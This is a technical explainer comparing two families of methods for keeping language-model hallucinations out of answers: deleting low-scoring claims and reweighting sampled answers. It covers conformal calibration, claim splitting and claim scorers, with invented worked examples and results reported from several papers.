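# Deleting false claims versus reweighting what a language model samples

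## Two ways to keep false claims out of an answer

A large language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, picking each according to probabilities fixed by its training on a large body of writing. The text is usually fluent, and some of it is false. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call them "plausible falsehoods" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked one open-source model three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

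Claim deletion and reweighted sampling are two families of methods for keeping false claims from the reader. Claim deletion removes claims that look unreliable from a finished answer. Reweighted sampling changes the probability of each whole answer so that reliable answers come up more often. Both can use conformal prediction to provide a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The resulting answers can differ greatly, especially when the claims in an answer depend on one another, as the steps of a calculation do.

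### What counts as a false claim

A claim is a statement in an answer that can be judged true or false. It is often a sentence or part of one, and a single sentence may contain several. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), which introduced claim deletion with a guarantee, uses an example sentence about Abraham Lincoln that makes three claims, about his birthplace, his job and what he was best known for. The sentence gives his birthplace as Idaho, which is wrong, but a reader can delete that claim and keep the other two.

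Whether a claim counts as false depends on what it is checked against. The word "hallucination" first referred to machine translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Work on summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true in the world. Today it mostly means fluent content that is factually wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and proposes that evaluators first name a reference, such as a document, a database or the established facts, and then call an answer hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. Suppose the prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that a fictional character has no real address. The reply is correct about the world, but it is a hallucination if the prompt is the reference. Liu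 and colleagues also distinguish "unknown" from "false", so a claim nobody can check does not automatically count as an error.

*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, reserves "hallucination" for conflict with the input or the training data. It treats factual error separately, since a model may faithfully reproduce a fact that has gone out of date. For deletion and reweighting, this distinction matters less than how claims are labelled, because any guarantee holds only relative to the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by hand with Google and counted unverifiable ones as failures. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, the main source for the reweighting approach, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each line of a biography true if the subject's Wikipedia article supports it and false if the article contradicts it. The model had to choose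 one of these labels even when the article did neither. So "80% factual" means something different in each paper. In their main results, both papers count a whole answer as incorrect if it contains even one false claim.

### One distribution, two operations on it

A language model defines a probability distribution p(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is a complete answer. For each possible answer, p(y|x) is the probability that the model produces exactly that text when given x, and these probabilities add up to one. The model samples one answer each time a user submits the prompt, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which is how Kalai got three different dates for a birthday. The model's error rate on a prompt is the total probability of all the answers that contain a false claim.

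Claim deletion does not change this distribution. The model samples one answer y, and a procedure called the scorer estimates the reliability of each claim in it. A function F then removes every claim whose estimate falls below a cutoff, leaving a shorter answer F(y). Because F can only delete text, it can remove a wrong step but cannot replace it with the right one.

Reweighted sampling draws from a different distribution:

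p(y|x) · Φ(y|x) / Z(x)

Here Φ(y|x) is a non-negative weight that is larger for answers judged more reliable. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the whole answer passes a test and 0 if it fails. Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) · Φ(y|x) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one again. With a pass-or-fail weight, Z(x) is the acceptance share for that prompt, the probability that an ordinary draw from the model passes.

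Emmenegger and colleagues use Bayesian terms, calling p the "prior" and the reweighted distribution the "posterior", which is the model's distribution conditional on the answer having passed. Passing answers keep their relative probabilities. If the only two that pass had probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, they now have 0.6 and 0.4. Every answer that comes out is therefore a text the model could have written unaided, with nothing removed or reordered. Deletion does not guarantee this and may produce a text that the model itself would hardly ever write.

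### An invented example

In a made-up problem, twelve boxes hold five pens each, eight of the pens are broken, and four people share the rest equally. The task is to find how many pens each person gets. We assume that a model gives only three answers and that a perfect scorer recognises every false claim.

| Answer | Probability | Pens in all | Unbroken pens | Pens per person | Left after deletion | Probability after reweighting |
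|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 52 | 13 | all three steps | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 56 (false) | 48 (false) | 12 (false) | nothing | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | 56 (false) | 14 (false) | "60 pens in all" | 0 |

Before filtering, half of the answers contain a false claim. Deletion and reweighting both bring that to zero. With deletion, the reader gets the full solution 50% of the time, a blank 30% of the time, and only the remark that there are 60 pens the other 20%. Reweighting gives A a weight of 1 and B and C a weight of 0, so Z = 0.5 and A's new probability is 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, which means the reader gets the full solution every time.

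The table judges each step by whether it is true of the pens. One can also judge a step by whether it follows from the steps before it, as Emmenegger and colleagues did for mathematics. B's later steps then pass, because 56 minus 8 is 48 and a quarter of 48 is 12. Deletion would remove only the opening line, so the reader would see "48 unbroken pens, 12 each", a wrong result correctly calculated from a number that is no longer shown. Reweighting rejects B under either standard, because one false step is enough.

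Reweighting's whole advantage here comes from replacing a bad answer with a new one, which works only if the model can produce a good answer. If the model produced only B and C, no answer would pass, Z would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this by mixing a fixed "I don't know" reply into the model's distribution. Deletion would still keep answer C's claim about the 60 pens. Rejecting the whole answer is also not obviously wise for the sentence about Lincoln, because it would discard two correct facts that don't depend on the wrong birthplace.

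### Calibration with checked examples

Real scorers give high scores to some false claims and low scores to some true ones, so a cutoff of 0.9, for example, does not guarantee that 90% of the remaining answers are free of false claims. Conformal calibration instead chooses the cutoff using a calibration set, a collection of prompts with answers whose claims somebody has already checked. The user also sets an error target, α (alpha), which is the largest share of outputs containing a false claim that they will tolerate.

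The argument behind deletion relies mainly on ranks. Suppose there are 99 checked prompts and α is 0.1 (invented numbers again). For each prompt, the method finds the lowest cutoff such that it and every higher cutoff remove all false claims, then sorts these 99 values from low to high. A new prompt also has such a value, but it is unknown because nobody has checked the answer. If the new prompt is of the same kind as the others, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them. There is therefore a 90% chance that its value is no higher than the 90th on the list, in which case using the 90th value as the cutoff removes all its false claims. With n checked prompts, the position to use is (n+1)(1−α), rounded up.

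The guarantee holds even if the scorer is bad. A bad scorer gives high scores to false claims, which raises the cutoff until few claims survive. The analysis is harder for reweighting, because moving the cutoff changes the distribution the answers come from, but the guarantee takes the same form. Emmenegger and colleagues write it as an expected loss of at most α, where the loss is 1 for an answer with any false claim and 0 otherwise.

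The guarantee depends on the new prompt being "of the same kind" as the calibration prompts. The technical term is exchangeability, which means that the calibration prompts and the new one could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. Prompts drawn at random from one source meet this condition, but it fails when a system is calibrated on questions about famous people and then used on questions about obscure ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deletion on models that answer from supplied reference texts and found that the guarantee did not hold up when the new data differed from the calibration data.

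Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate. An error rate of 10% may consist of 2% on easy prompts and 18% on an equal number of hard ones, and a user who asks only hard questions gets the 18%. Mohri and Hashimoto warn of this problem when a calibration set mixes tasks or users. The guarantee also averages over random choices of calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto split 50 annotated examples in half 1,000 times, set the cutoff on one half and measured the share of error-free outputs on the other. That share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that spread must come from measuring on only 25 examples, but somebody who calibrates once on a small set and keeps the cutoff for a year relies on a single calibration set, whose error rate may differ from the average.

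### Why an empty answer passes

An answer that makes no claims contains no false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto define the empty answer as correct, and their proof depends on this. A high enough cutoff removes every claim from any answer, so every calibration prompt has some cutoff at which the answer counts as correct. Emmenegger and colleagues likewise give the "I don't know" reply the top score and a loss of zero. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always replies "I don't know" never errs. An empty answer or an "I don't know" reply is an abstention, and under both methods a system can meet its error target by abstaining often enough.

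Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, split the guaranteed quantity into its two parts:

P(no unsupported claim) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(no unsupported claim, given not empty)

They applied deletion to systems that search for evidence before answering. With GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions (a set of real queries to Google's search engine) and a target of 95%, only 17% of the answers kept any claims. Of those, 89% were fully supported by the evidence. With these numbers, the formula gives an overall rate of about 98%, which is above the target. Yet only about 15% of questions received a non-empty, fully supported answer, compared with 65% without the filter.

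That is the most extreme result among the six combinations of model and question set they tried; in the least extreme, 60% of the answers kept something. The setup also put deletion at a disadvantage. With 30 calibration questions, a 95% target puts the cutoff at the very top of the list, so one badly scored claim can determine it, and the scorer measured little more than similarity between pieces of text. But better scoring would not remove the loophole. The 89% for non-empty answers falls short of 95% because the guarantee covers all outputs together, including empty ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports even lower rates for non-empty answers, 78% and 72%.

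### Measuring what is left

A blank answer can have the same error rate as a good one, so comparing the two methods requires other measures. The easiest to compute is claim retention, the share of an answer's original claims that survives, averaged over answers. For deletion in the pen example, it is 57% (all of A, none of B, a third of C). But claim retention counts every claim equally, and the third of C that survives doesn't help someone who wants to know how many pens each person gets.

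Emmenegger and colleagues call a solution to a mathematics problem complete if it reaches a correct final answer, and they judge a biography's completeness by whether it covers the most important facts. A text is helpful if it would satisfy the person who asked, and fluent if its sentences read smoothly, without abrupt jumps. To be coherent, it must read smoothly and its claims must also fit together, with none depending on a statement that has been removed. For example, "48 unbroken pens, 12 each" is fluent enough but not coherent.

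Claim retention is also a poor way to compare the two methods. It compares an output with the longer answer it was cut from, but an answer drawn from the reweighted distribution was never cut, so its retention is always 100%, whether it is a full solution or two safe sentences. To compare the methods fairly, evaluators have to judge the finished texts and report separately how often each method returned no text worth judging.

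## Splitting an answer into claims and scoring each one

Both methods need a list of the claims in an answer and a score for each claim before deleting or reweighting anything. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the final text.

### Producing the list

Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write the answer, then used a separate GPT-4 call with a different prompt to rewrite it as a list of individual claims. This works on any text, including prose that puts several facts in one sentence. But the claims are paraphrases, so they may not mean quite what the original meant.

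Emmenegger and colleagues instead changed the prompt that produces the answer. For biographies, they asked the model to keep each sentence "focused on a single fact". For mathematics, they asked for exactly one sentence per reasoning step. A program then cut the text at sentence boundaries. They split answers this way both for reweighting and for their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion, so the two methods can be compared directly.

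Each claim is word for word what the generator wrote, because no model rewrites anything. But the instruction changes the base model's distribution before any filtering, and the text is made up of short, clipped sentences even if every claim passes. The splitting also depends on the generator following the instruction. Even the prompt's sample biography of Einstein includes the sentence "He was born in Germany in 1879", which gives both a place and a year. If the year were wrong, the whole sentence would count as false, and deleting it would also remove the correct country.

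In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) split the same answers into sentences and into smaller claims to measure how much the size of the pieces matters. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were true but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail makes a whole sentence false. Scorers were also worse at telling true from false for sentences than for claims. The sentences were ordinary prose, so the gap is probably smaller when the prompt asks for one fact per sentence.

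### What a claim loses outside its sentence

Splitting too finely causes a different problem, because a claim can lose the qualifications that made it true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, an earlier system, splits text into statements of subject, relation and object. It puts the population of 64.5 million in one statement, and the year and the exclusion in separate ones. A source that counts the overseas departments would then contradict the population statement, even though the original sentence was right. Another system, VeriScore, keeps everything in one claim, so if the year is wrong, the population figure is marked false too.

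*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives a two-part test for whether a claim can stand alone. A reader must be able to understand it without the surrounding text, and it must mean the same thing alone as it did in context. "He was born in Germany in 1879" fails the first part because the reader can't tell who "he" is. The bare claim about France's population is clear but fails the second part. This failure is harder to catch because the claim doesn't look incomplete.

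*DecMetrics* (2025) describes two ways to restore the missing context. Software can work out what each pronoun refers to, or a language model can rewrite the claim with more detail. According to Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, SAFE focuses on pronouns and similar references, Molecular Facts on distinguishing people or things with the same name, and VeriScore on times and places. Their own system, TriQua, keeps a short core statement and attaches each qualification to it separately, with a label. A checker can then mark the population right even when the year is wrong.

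Two language models judged the claims that the three systems extracted from 200 long GPT-4 answers about subjects such as business and virology. The judges rated 91–93% of RefChecker's claims as faithful to the original text, against 96–97% for VeriScore and 98–99% for TriQua. VeriScore had the highest share of claims that could stand alone, at 97–98%, but it sometimes made them stand alone by adding information that was not in the answer. The two judges agreed only moderately on finer points, so small differences between the systems may not mean much.

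Even 96–97% accuracy in extracting claims is a problem under a standard that allows no false claims. VeriScore extracted about 53 claims per answer, so roughly two of them would not match what the answer said. If one of those is false, the answer fails for an error the generator never made. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also found that splitting can make checking worse when the text is short and the evidence is already at hand. With the larger of two models as the checker, judging a short statement whole gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly assigned labels) of 86.2, against 85.9 with TriQua's splitting. With the smaller model, the scores were 87.6 and 83.5. Splitting did worse mainly because a statement fails if any one of its pieces is rejected, so more true statements failed.

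Emmenegger and colleagues leave the "he" in the sentence rather than rewriting it. They give the scorer the original request and the earlier sentences, which is enough to identify Einstein.

### Kinds of scorer

Most scorers fall into one of four groups.

| Scorer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the prompt and the claim, sometimes with earlier claims or a source text | a number from 0 to 1, written out by a language model |
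| Frequency | the claim and several new answers to the same prompt | how many of those answers contain or support the claim |
| Token probability | the same as for stated confidence, with a request for a one-letter verdict | the probability the model gives to "true" as its next token |
| Entailment check | the claim and a source text | the probability that the source supports the claim |

Stated confidence is the simplest score. Emmenegger and colleagues told GPT-4o to give 1 to obvious truths, 0 to plain falsehoods and something in between when unsure. The scores cluster on a few round numbers, which makes it impossible to set a cutoff finely enough, so the researchers add a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. Sentences that make no claim, such as "let me think", get a 1.

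A frequency scorer relies on the fact that a model's made-up claims tend to vary more between answers than its correct ones. When Kalai asked for his birthday three times, he got three different dates, and each would have scored badly because the other two answers didn't support it. Mohri and Hashimoto sampled five alternative answers and had GPT-4 count how many contained the claim. Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten and used an entailment model, a fairly small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, to estimate the probability that each answer supports the claim. They then averaged those probabilities. Both scores measure consistency, so a false claim that the model repeats every time will score as well as a true one.

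Token probabilities also come from a language model's judgement, but the scorer reads them directly instead of asking for a number. Emmenegger and colleagues allow three verdicts, true (T), neutral (N) and false (F), and compute

s = (p_T + p_N) / (p_T + p_N + p_F)

so that a neutral remark counts as safe. This is cheaper than having the model write out its reasoning and a number, though it requires access to the probabilities, which some model providers do not offer.

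An entailment check needs a source text. Chen and colleagues found that when one was available, small entailment models matched or beat the stated confidence of much larger language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that most of the other uncertainty measures for short answers don't apply directly to a single claim inside a long answer. One way to adapt them is to turn each claim into a question and see whether the model answers it consistently. This often fails when the claims are small. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, Bouchard and colleagues consider the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time and appear unreliable. A question that allows only one answer,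 such as whether she was an actor, gives that answer away.

### Which scorers rank claims best

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto compared five scorers on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Two were baselines. One assigned random scores, and the other gave each claim a lower score than the one before it, so that deletion starts at the end of the answer. Two were usable scorers, stated confidence and frequency. The fifth, the oracle, used each claim's hand-checked label to show how well deletion would work with perfect information.

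Frequency scoring looked the most promising. On biographies, it raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half the claims. On questions from Google users, the share rose by about 15 percentage points when a quarter of the claims were removed, and on mathematics it rose by a similar amount when about a tenth were removed. Roughly three quarters of the answers in these two datasets already had no false claims.

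Bouchard and colleagues ran a larger and more recent comparison, using five models from 2024 and 2025, 500 biography prompts, and 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect scoring gives 1.

Checking each claim against the ten resampled answers scored 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the science and geography questions. It was the best method, or within 0.01 of the best, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The method that came closest pools the claims from all the answers, links each claim to the answers that support it, and scores the claim by how central it is in that network. It takes considerably more computation and improves the score by less than 0.01. Stated confidence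 scored lower than both, and turning claims into questions scored lowest, mostly below 0.65.

The 2024 result in favour of frequency also holds on newer models, but 0.72 to 0.79 is not very good. On biographies, a false claim outranks a true one at least one time in five. Filtering still helps on average. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. But if errors are independent, an answer with 12 claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only about a 28% chance of containing no false claims. Errors probably cluster in answers about obscure people, which would make the real share of error-free answers higher, though still well below 90%.

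Frequency scoring also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to generate several extra complete answers for each one it scores. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from generating more than five extra answers.

### Scoring a claim on the assumption that earlier ones are right

A scorer can judge a claim by itself or assume that everything before it is right. Emmenegger and colleagues take the second approach. In their prompt, they list the earlier claims with the instruction to "assume these are correct" and ask about the new one.

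In the pens example, suppose a scorer assigns a 60% chance that the solution's total number of pens is right. The next two steps subtract the broken pens and divide by four, with no arithmetic errors. If the scorer judges each step by itself, all three should get 0.6, because the later results are wrong whenever the total is wrong. If it assumes the earlier steps are correct, the scores should be 0.6, 1 and 1.

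Multiplying the scores gives an estimate of the probability that the whole solution is right. The separate scores give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, which counts the same doubt three times. The conditional scores give 0.6, which is correct because only the total can be wrong. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) multiplies separate scores, each combined from several models, but it treats independence between claims only as an idealised benchmark and relies on calibration for its guarantee.

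Conditional scores suit a method that accepts or rejects the whole answer, but they are awkward for deletion, which can remove a wrong total but keep the results calculated from it, as with answer B.

### The product as an estimate for the whole answer

For an answer y with K claims, Emmenegger and colleagues define the whole-answer score as

S(y|x) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where s₁ is the score of the first claim, s₂ the score of the second on the assumption that the first is right, and so on. This follows the chain rule of probability. If the first claim has a 0.9 chance of being right, and the second has a 0.8 chance when the first is right, then both are right with probability 0.72.

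The product of the scores equals the probability that the whole answer is right if two conditions hold. First, each score must be calibrated, so that among all cases with the same prompt, the same earlier scores and no earlier mistakes, a claim scored 0.8 is right 80% of the time. Second, a new score must add no information about whether the earlier claims are right beyond what the earlier scores gave. Under these conditions, the chance that the first k claims are all right is s_k, the score of claim k, times the chance that the first k−1 are, and repeating this back to the first claim gives the product. A user who wanted at least 90% of accepted answers to be free of false claims could then accept those with a product of at least 0.9, with no calibration set.

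Neither condition is realistic. Emmenegger and colleagues say that real scores are far from calibrated in this sense, and Bouchard and colleagues found that even ordinary claim scores, without the assumption about earlier claims, were at best moderately calibrated. The second condition fails whenever a solution includes a check of its earlier steps. For example, the last line might substitute the result back into the original equation. A mismatch is evidence of an earlier mistake, while a match should raise confidence in the earlier steps, but the product cannot rise because every score is at most 1. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore use the product only to rank answers, and they choose the cutoff by conformal calibration, which requires neither condition.

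### Long answers get lower scores

Each additional claim multiplies the score by another number, usually below 1. Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, which is about 0.60.

| Number of claims | Product if each scores 0.95 | Product if each scores 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The answers in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments had about 25 claims each. An answer of that length would reach 0.9 only if its claims scored about 0.996 on average.

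Some of this penalty is justified, because if each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, a longer answer is more likely to contain an error, and one error is enough to fail it. But the product also compounds a scorer's underestimates. If the claims are 99% reliable and the scorer gives them 0.95, a ten-claim answer gets 0.60 when it should get 0.90. The random amount that Emmenegger and colleagues add to each score has a similar effect. A claim with a perfect 1 ends up between 0.99 and 1, so 25 perfect claims have an average product of about 0.88. Harmless filler lowers the score in the same way.

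Calibration can lower the cutoff to compensate, but it cannot change how the answers rank. With a cutoff of 0.7 and claims that each score 0.95, a five-claim biography passes and a ten-claim biography fails, even if both are true. Reweighted sampling with this score therefore tends to favour short answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's deletion method avoids this effect because it compares each claim with the cutoff separately.

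One could instead use the geometric mean, the K-th root of the product, which gives 0.95 to any answer whose claims all score 0.95, whatever its length. The calibration guarantee would still hold, but the geometric mean ignores the extra risk in a long answer. A plain average also hides a single low-scoring claim. Nine claims at 1 and one at 0.1 average 0.91, while their product is 0.1. Bouchard and colleagues found that, overall, averaging best predicted the share of true claims in an answer, and that taking the lowest claim score did markedly worse. But taking the lowest score makes more sense if a single false claim is unacceptable, and they suggest it for high-risk uses.

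### Changing the scorer

In the first of two checks on how much their results depend on the scorer, Emmenegger and colleagues had GPT-4o score the claims in biographies using either its stated confidence or its token probabilities. Both versions met the error target. The reweighted answers were about equally useful with either, while deletion did slightly better with token probabilities at strict targets, where more of its non-empty answers were free of false claims.

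The second check used smaller models on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions instead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama used elsewhere, and GPT-4o-mini scored them instead of GPT-4o. The paper's text describes replacing the generator and scorer together, but its figure caption describes comparing the two scorers on the small model's solutions. The error rate again stayed within the target. Usefulness changed somewhat at strict targets, but the differences were small overall.

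Calibration maintains the error target whatever the scorer, so the small differences in usefulness are a better basis for comparing scorers than error rates are. But the range of scorers was narrow. All of them were GPT-4o or its smaller sibling judging claims from the prompt and the earlier claims, and neither check included frequency scoring or an entailment model with a source text. A weak scorer could also do more harm in a system that keeps drawing answers until one passes, because each draw is another chance for a false answer to get a high score.

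## Deleting the claims that score below a calibrated cutoff

Once every claim has a score, deletion needs only a cutoff. Mohri and Hashimoto choose it with the ranking procedure outlined earlier.

### Working out the cutoff

For each calibration answer, the method finds r, the lowest cutoff that removes all the answer's false claims. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. The method then sorts the n values of r in ascending order and uses the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as its cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up.

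In the invented example below, a model has written nine short biographies and somebody has checked them. Scores have two decimal places, so r is 0.01 above the highest score of any false claim.

| Position | Subject | Highest score of a false claim | Lowest safe cutoff (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | famous | no false claims | 0 |
| 2 | famous | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 3 | famous | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | famous | 0.52 | 0.53 |
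| 5 | famous | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 6 | obscure | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 7 | obscure | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 8 | obscure | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 9 | obscure | 0.93 | 0.94 |

With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is 0.79. If the claims in a new biography score 0.96, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.52, the method keeps the first three and deletes the other two, whether or not they are true.

By the earlier rank argument, the new biography's unknown r is equally likely to fall in any of ten positions. In eight of them, r is at most 0.79, so the cutoff removes all the false claims. In the other two, at least one false claim remains.

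Mohri and Hashimoto also prove that the share of error-free outputs exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), provided that no two answers have the same r and that putting the surviving claims back into prose neither adds nor drops any. With 99 checked answers, that limit is one percentage point. Calibration therefore deletes little more than it has to for a given scorer to reach 1−α.

With a small calibration set, meeting a strict error target can mean deleting most or all of the claims. At α = 0.1, the cutoff is the ninth of the nine biographies' values, so one badly scored claim raises it to 0.94 and the new biography keeps a single claim. At α = 0.05, the formula gives the tenth of nine values, which does not exist, so the only safe choice is to delete everything. With n calibration biographies, the strictest usable error target is 1/(n+1).

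### The 2024 results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 prompts for GPT-4 from each of FActScore (biographies), Natural Questions and MATH (competition mathematics problems). They did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by paid crowd-workers.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claims, before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% |
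| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 75% | 95% |

The figure for biographies is a range because the paper gives 30% in its introduction and about 25% in its results. At the 80% target, the losses were spread fairly evenly, with most biographies losing around half their claims. For example, the biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost the claims about his date and place of birth and his award nominations, but kept those about his newspaper, books and teaching.

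Averaged over the 1,000 random splits, the share of error-free outputs closely followed the target. Standard theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the spread between splits, the standard deviation of about 0.09 mentioned earlier, comes from the choice of calibration set. At an 80% target, the true error-free rate has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 25 calibration answers and about 0.01 with 1,000. Fifty answers were enough to show that the method works on average, but anyone who plans to keep a single cutoff would want many more.

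The researchers also tried a looser guarantee that requires only a set share of the surviving claims to be true (70% for biographies, 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for mathematics). This deleted fewer claims, but they describe the gain as small. The definition of r mentions every higher cutoff because, under this looser guarantee, raising the cutoff can remove a true claim and leave a false one, which lowers the share of true claims.

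### One cutoff for easy and hard prompts

In the example, the first five biographies are about famous people and the last four are about obscure ones. A cutoff of 0.61 would have removed every false claim from the five famous ones, so the cutoff of 0.79 deletes true claims from them for no benefit. Yet 0.79 is too low for one of the four obscure ones. The 80% average combines 100% for the famous group and 75% for the obscure group, before allowing for the new answer.

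Noh and colleagues measured the same effect on real data. With a single cutoff and an 80% target, biographies of the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views were error-free 74% of the time, compared with 85% for those with the most. They sorted answers to medical questions by a rough risk index, which is higher for answers that are longer or contain more numbers and words such as "always". The low-risk answers were error-free 84% of the time, and the high-risk answers 73% of the time.

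They also point out that r depends on just one claim per answer. If the scorer gives 0.95 to a single false claim, r rises above 0.95 however well it scored the rest. A longer answer is more likely to contain such a claim. Mislabelling a true claim as false can also raise r, because that claim is likely to have a high score.

This may explain why the single cutoff did so much worse in their tests than in 2024. At the 80% target, it kept only 2% of the claims in biographies, where Mohri and Hashimoto had kept about half. The newer biographies came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, and had about 27 claims each. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages. A weaker generator, longer answers and noisier labels would all raise the cutoff.

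### Letting the cutoff depend on the prompt

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, replaced the single cutoff with a function g of the prompt and the answer. Its inputs can be things like the length of the prompt or the group the subject belongs to. They fit g to the calibration answers by quantile regression, which charges a penalty for each answer:

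- (1−α) × (r − g) if g is below the lowest safe cutoff r
- α × (g − r) if g is above it

With α = 0.1, a cutoff that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The fitted function g is therefore at or above r for about 90% of the calibration answers. The fit also includes the new answer, whose r is unknown, so the method tries different values of r and refits g with each. The cutoff is the largest value that does not exceed the refitted g for that answer.

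If the inputs include membership of certain groups, such as people from one country, the guarantee holds within each of those groups as well as overall, though strictly this requires a slightly randomised cutoff. Earlier work had proved that a useful guarantee for every individual prompt is impossible without strong assumptions about the data, so the user has to decide in advance which groups matter.

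The researchers tested this on biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by Wikipedia page views. The single cutoff missed its target by different amounts in different groups, while the new method was accurate in all of them. The new method kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about rarely viewed ones. However, the researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography because they wanted a guarantee that would still be useful for every topic. The test therefore does not show that error-free biographies of obscure people would keep much of their text.

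Their second change was to train the scorer. They combined four scores for each claim (frequency, stated confidence, token probability and position in the answer) and adjusted the weights to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. This is harder than ordinary training because changing the weights also moves the cutoff, so they had to derive how the cutoff responds. On over 4,000 medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a 90% target, the trained scorer kept 39% of the claims, compared with 24% for frequency scoring alone.

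Keeping 39% of the claims still leaves out most of the answer, so the researchers also tried setting a minimum share to keep and letting the guarantee vary. For each prompt, the method chooses an error target that should keep at least 70% of the claims, then tells the reader the resulting probability that the remaining text contains no unsupported claims. When one question asked how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, deletion removed nearly the whole answer at a fixed 90% probability but kept nearly all of it at 63%. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the outputs were free of unsupported claims.

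A full answer with an accurate label of 63% may be more useful than a nearly empty one with a label of 90%, if the reader sees the label and can check the answer. Noh and colleagues object that medicine and law need a fixed, low error rate. The labels are also less reliable than they look, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of those references. A correct claim that the reference omitted could count as an error.

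### Combining models and calibrating each group

The method of Noh and colleagues, called MACI (Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference), sets a fixed error target and a separate cutoff for each group of prompts. It differs from the earlier methods mainly in what it compares with the cutoff. It sorts the claims from the highest score to the lowest and multiplies the scores as it goes down the list, stopping when the product would fall below the cutoff. Scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give running products of 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.41, so a cutoff of 0.6 keeps three claims. A random draw sometimes admits one more claim at the boundary, which stops the method from being stricter than the target requires. (The paper's appendix describes a different product in the actual code, of one minus each score, starting from the least trusted claims.)

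The scores are weighted averages of the stated confidence of three models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose the weights to let through as few false claims as possible while keeping most of the true ones. Averaging helps because the models tend to miss different false claims.

They compared the three methods on 2,000 answers from each dataset, using 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows claim retention at a fixed 90% target. All three methods came within a percentage point of that target on both datasets.

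| Questions | Single cutoff | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |

MACI's error-free rates also varied less across risk groups. On medical questions with an 80% target, they were between 79% and 80% in all three groups. Some of the improvement comes from better scores, but MACI still kept the most claims when the researchers gave all three methods the same frequency scores. It was also faster because it does not need to generate extra answers. It took about 10 minutes for 500 biographies, compared with 27 minutes for the method of Cherian and colleagues.

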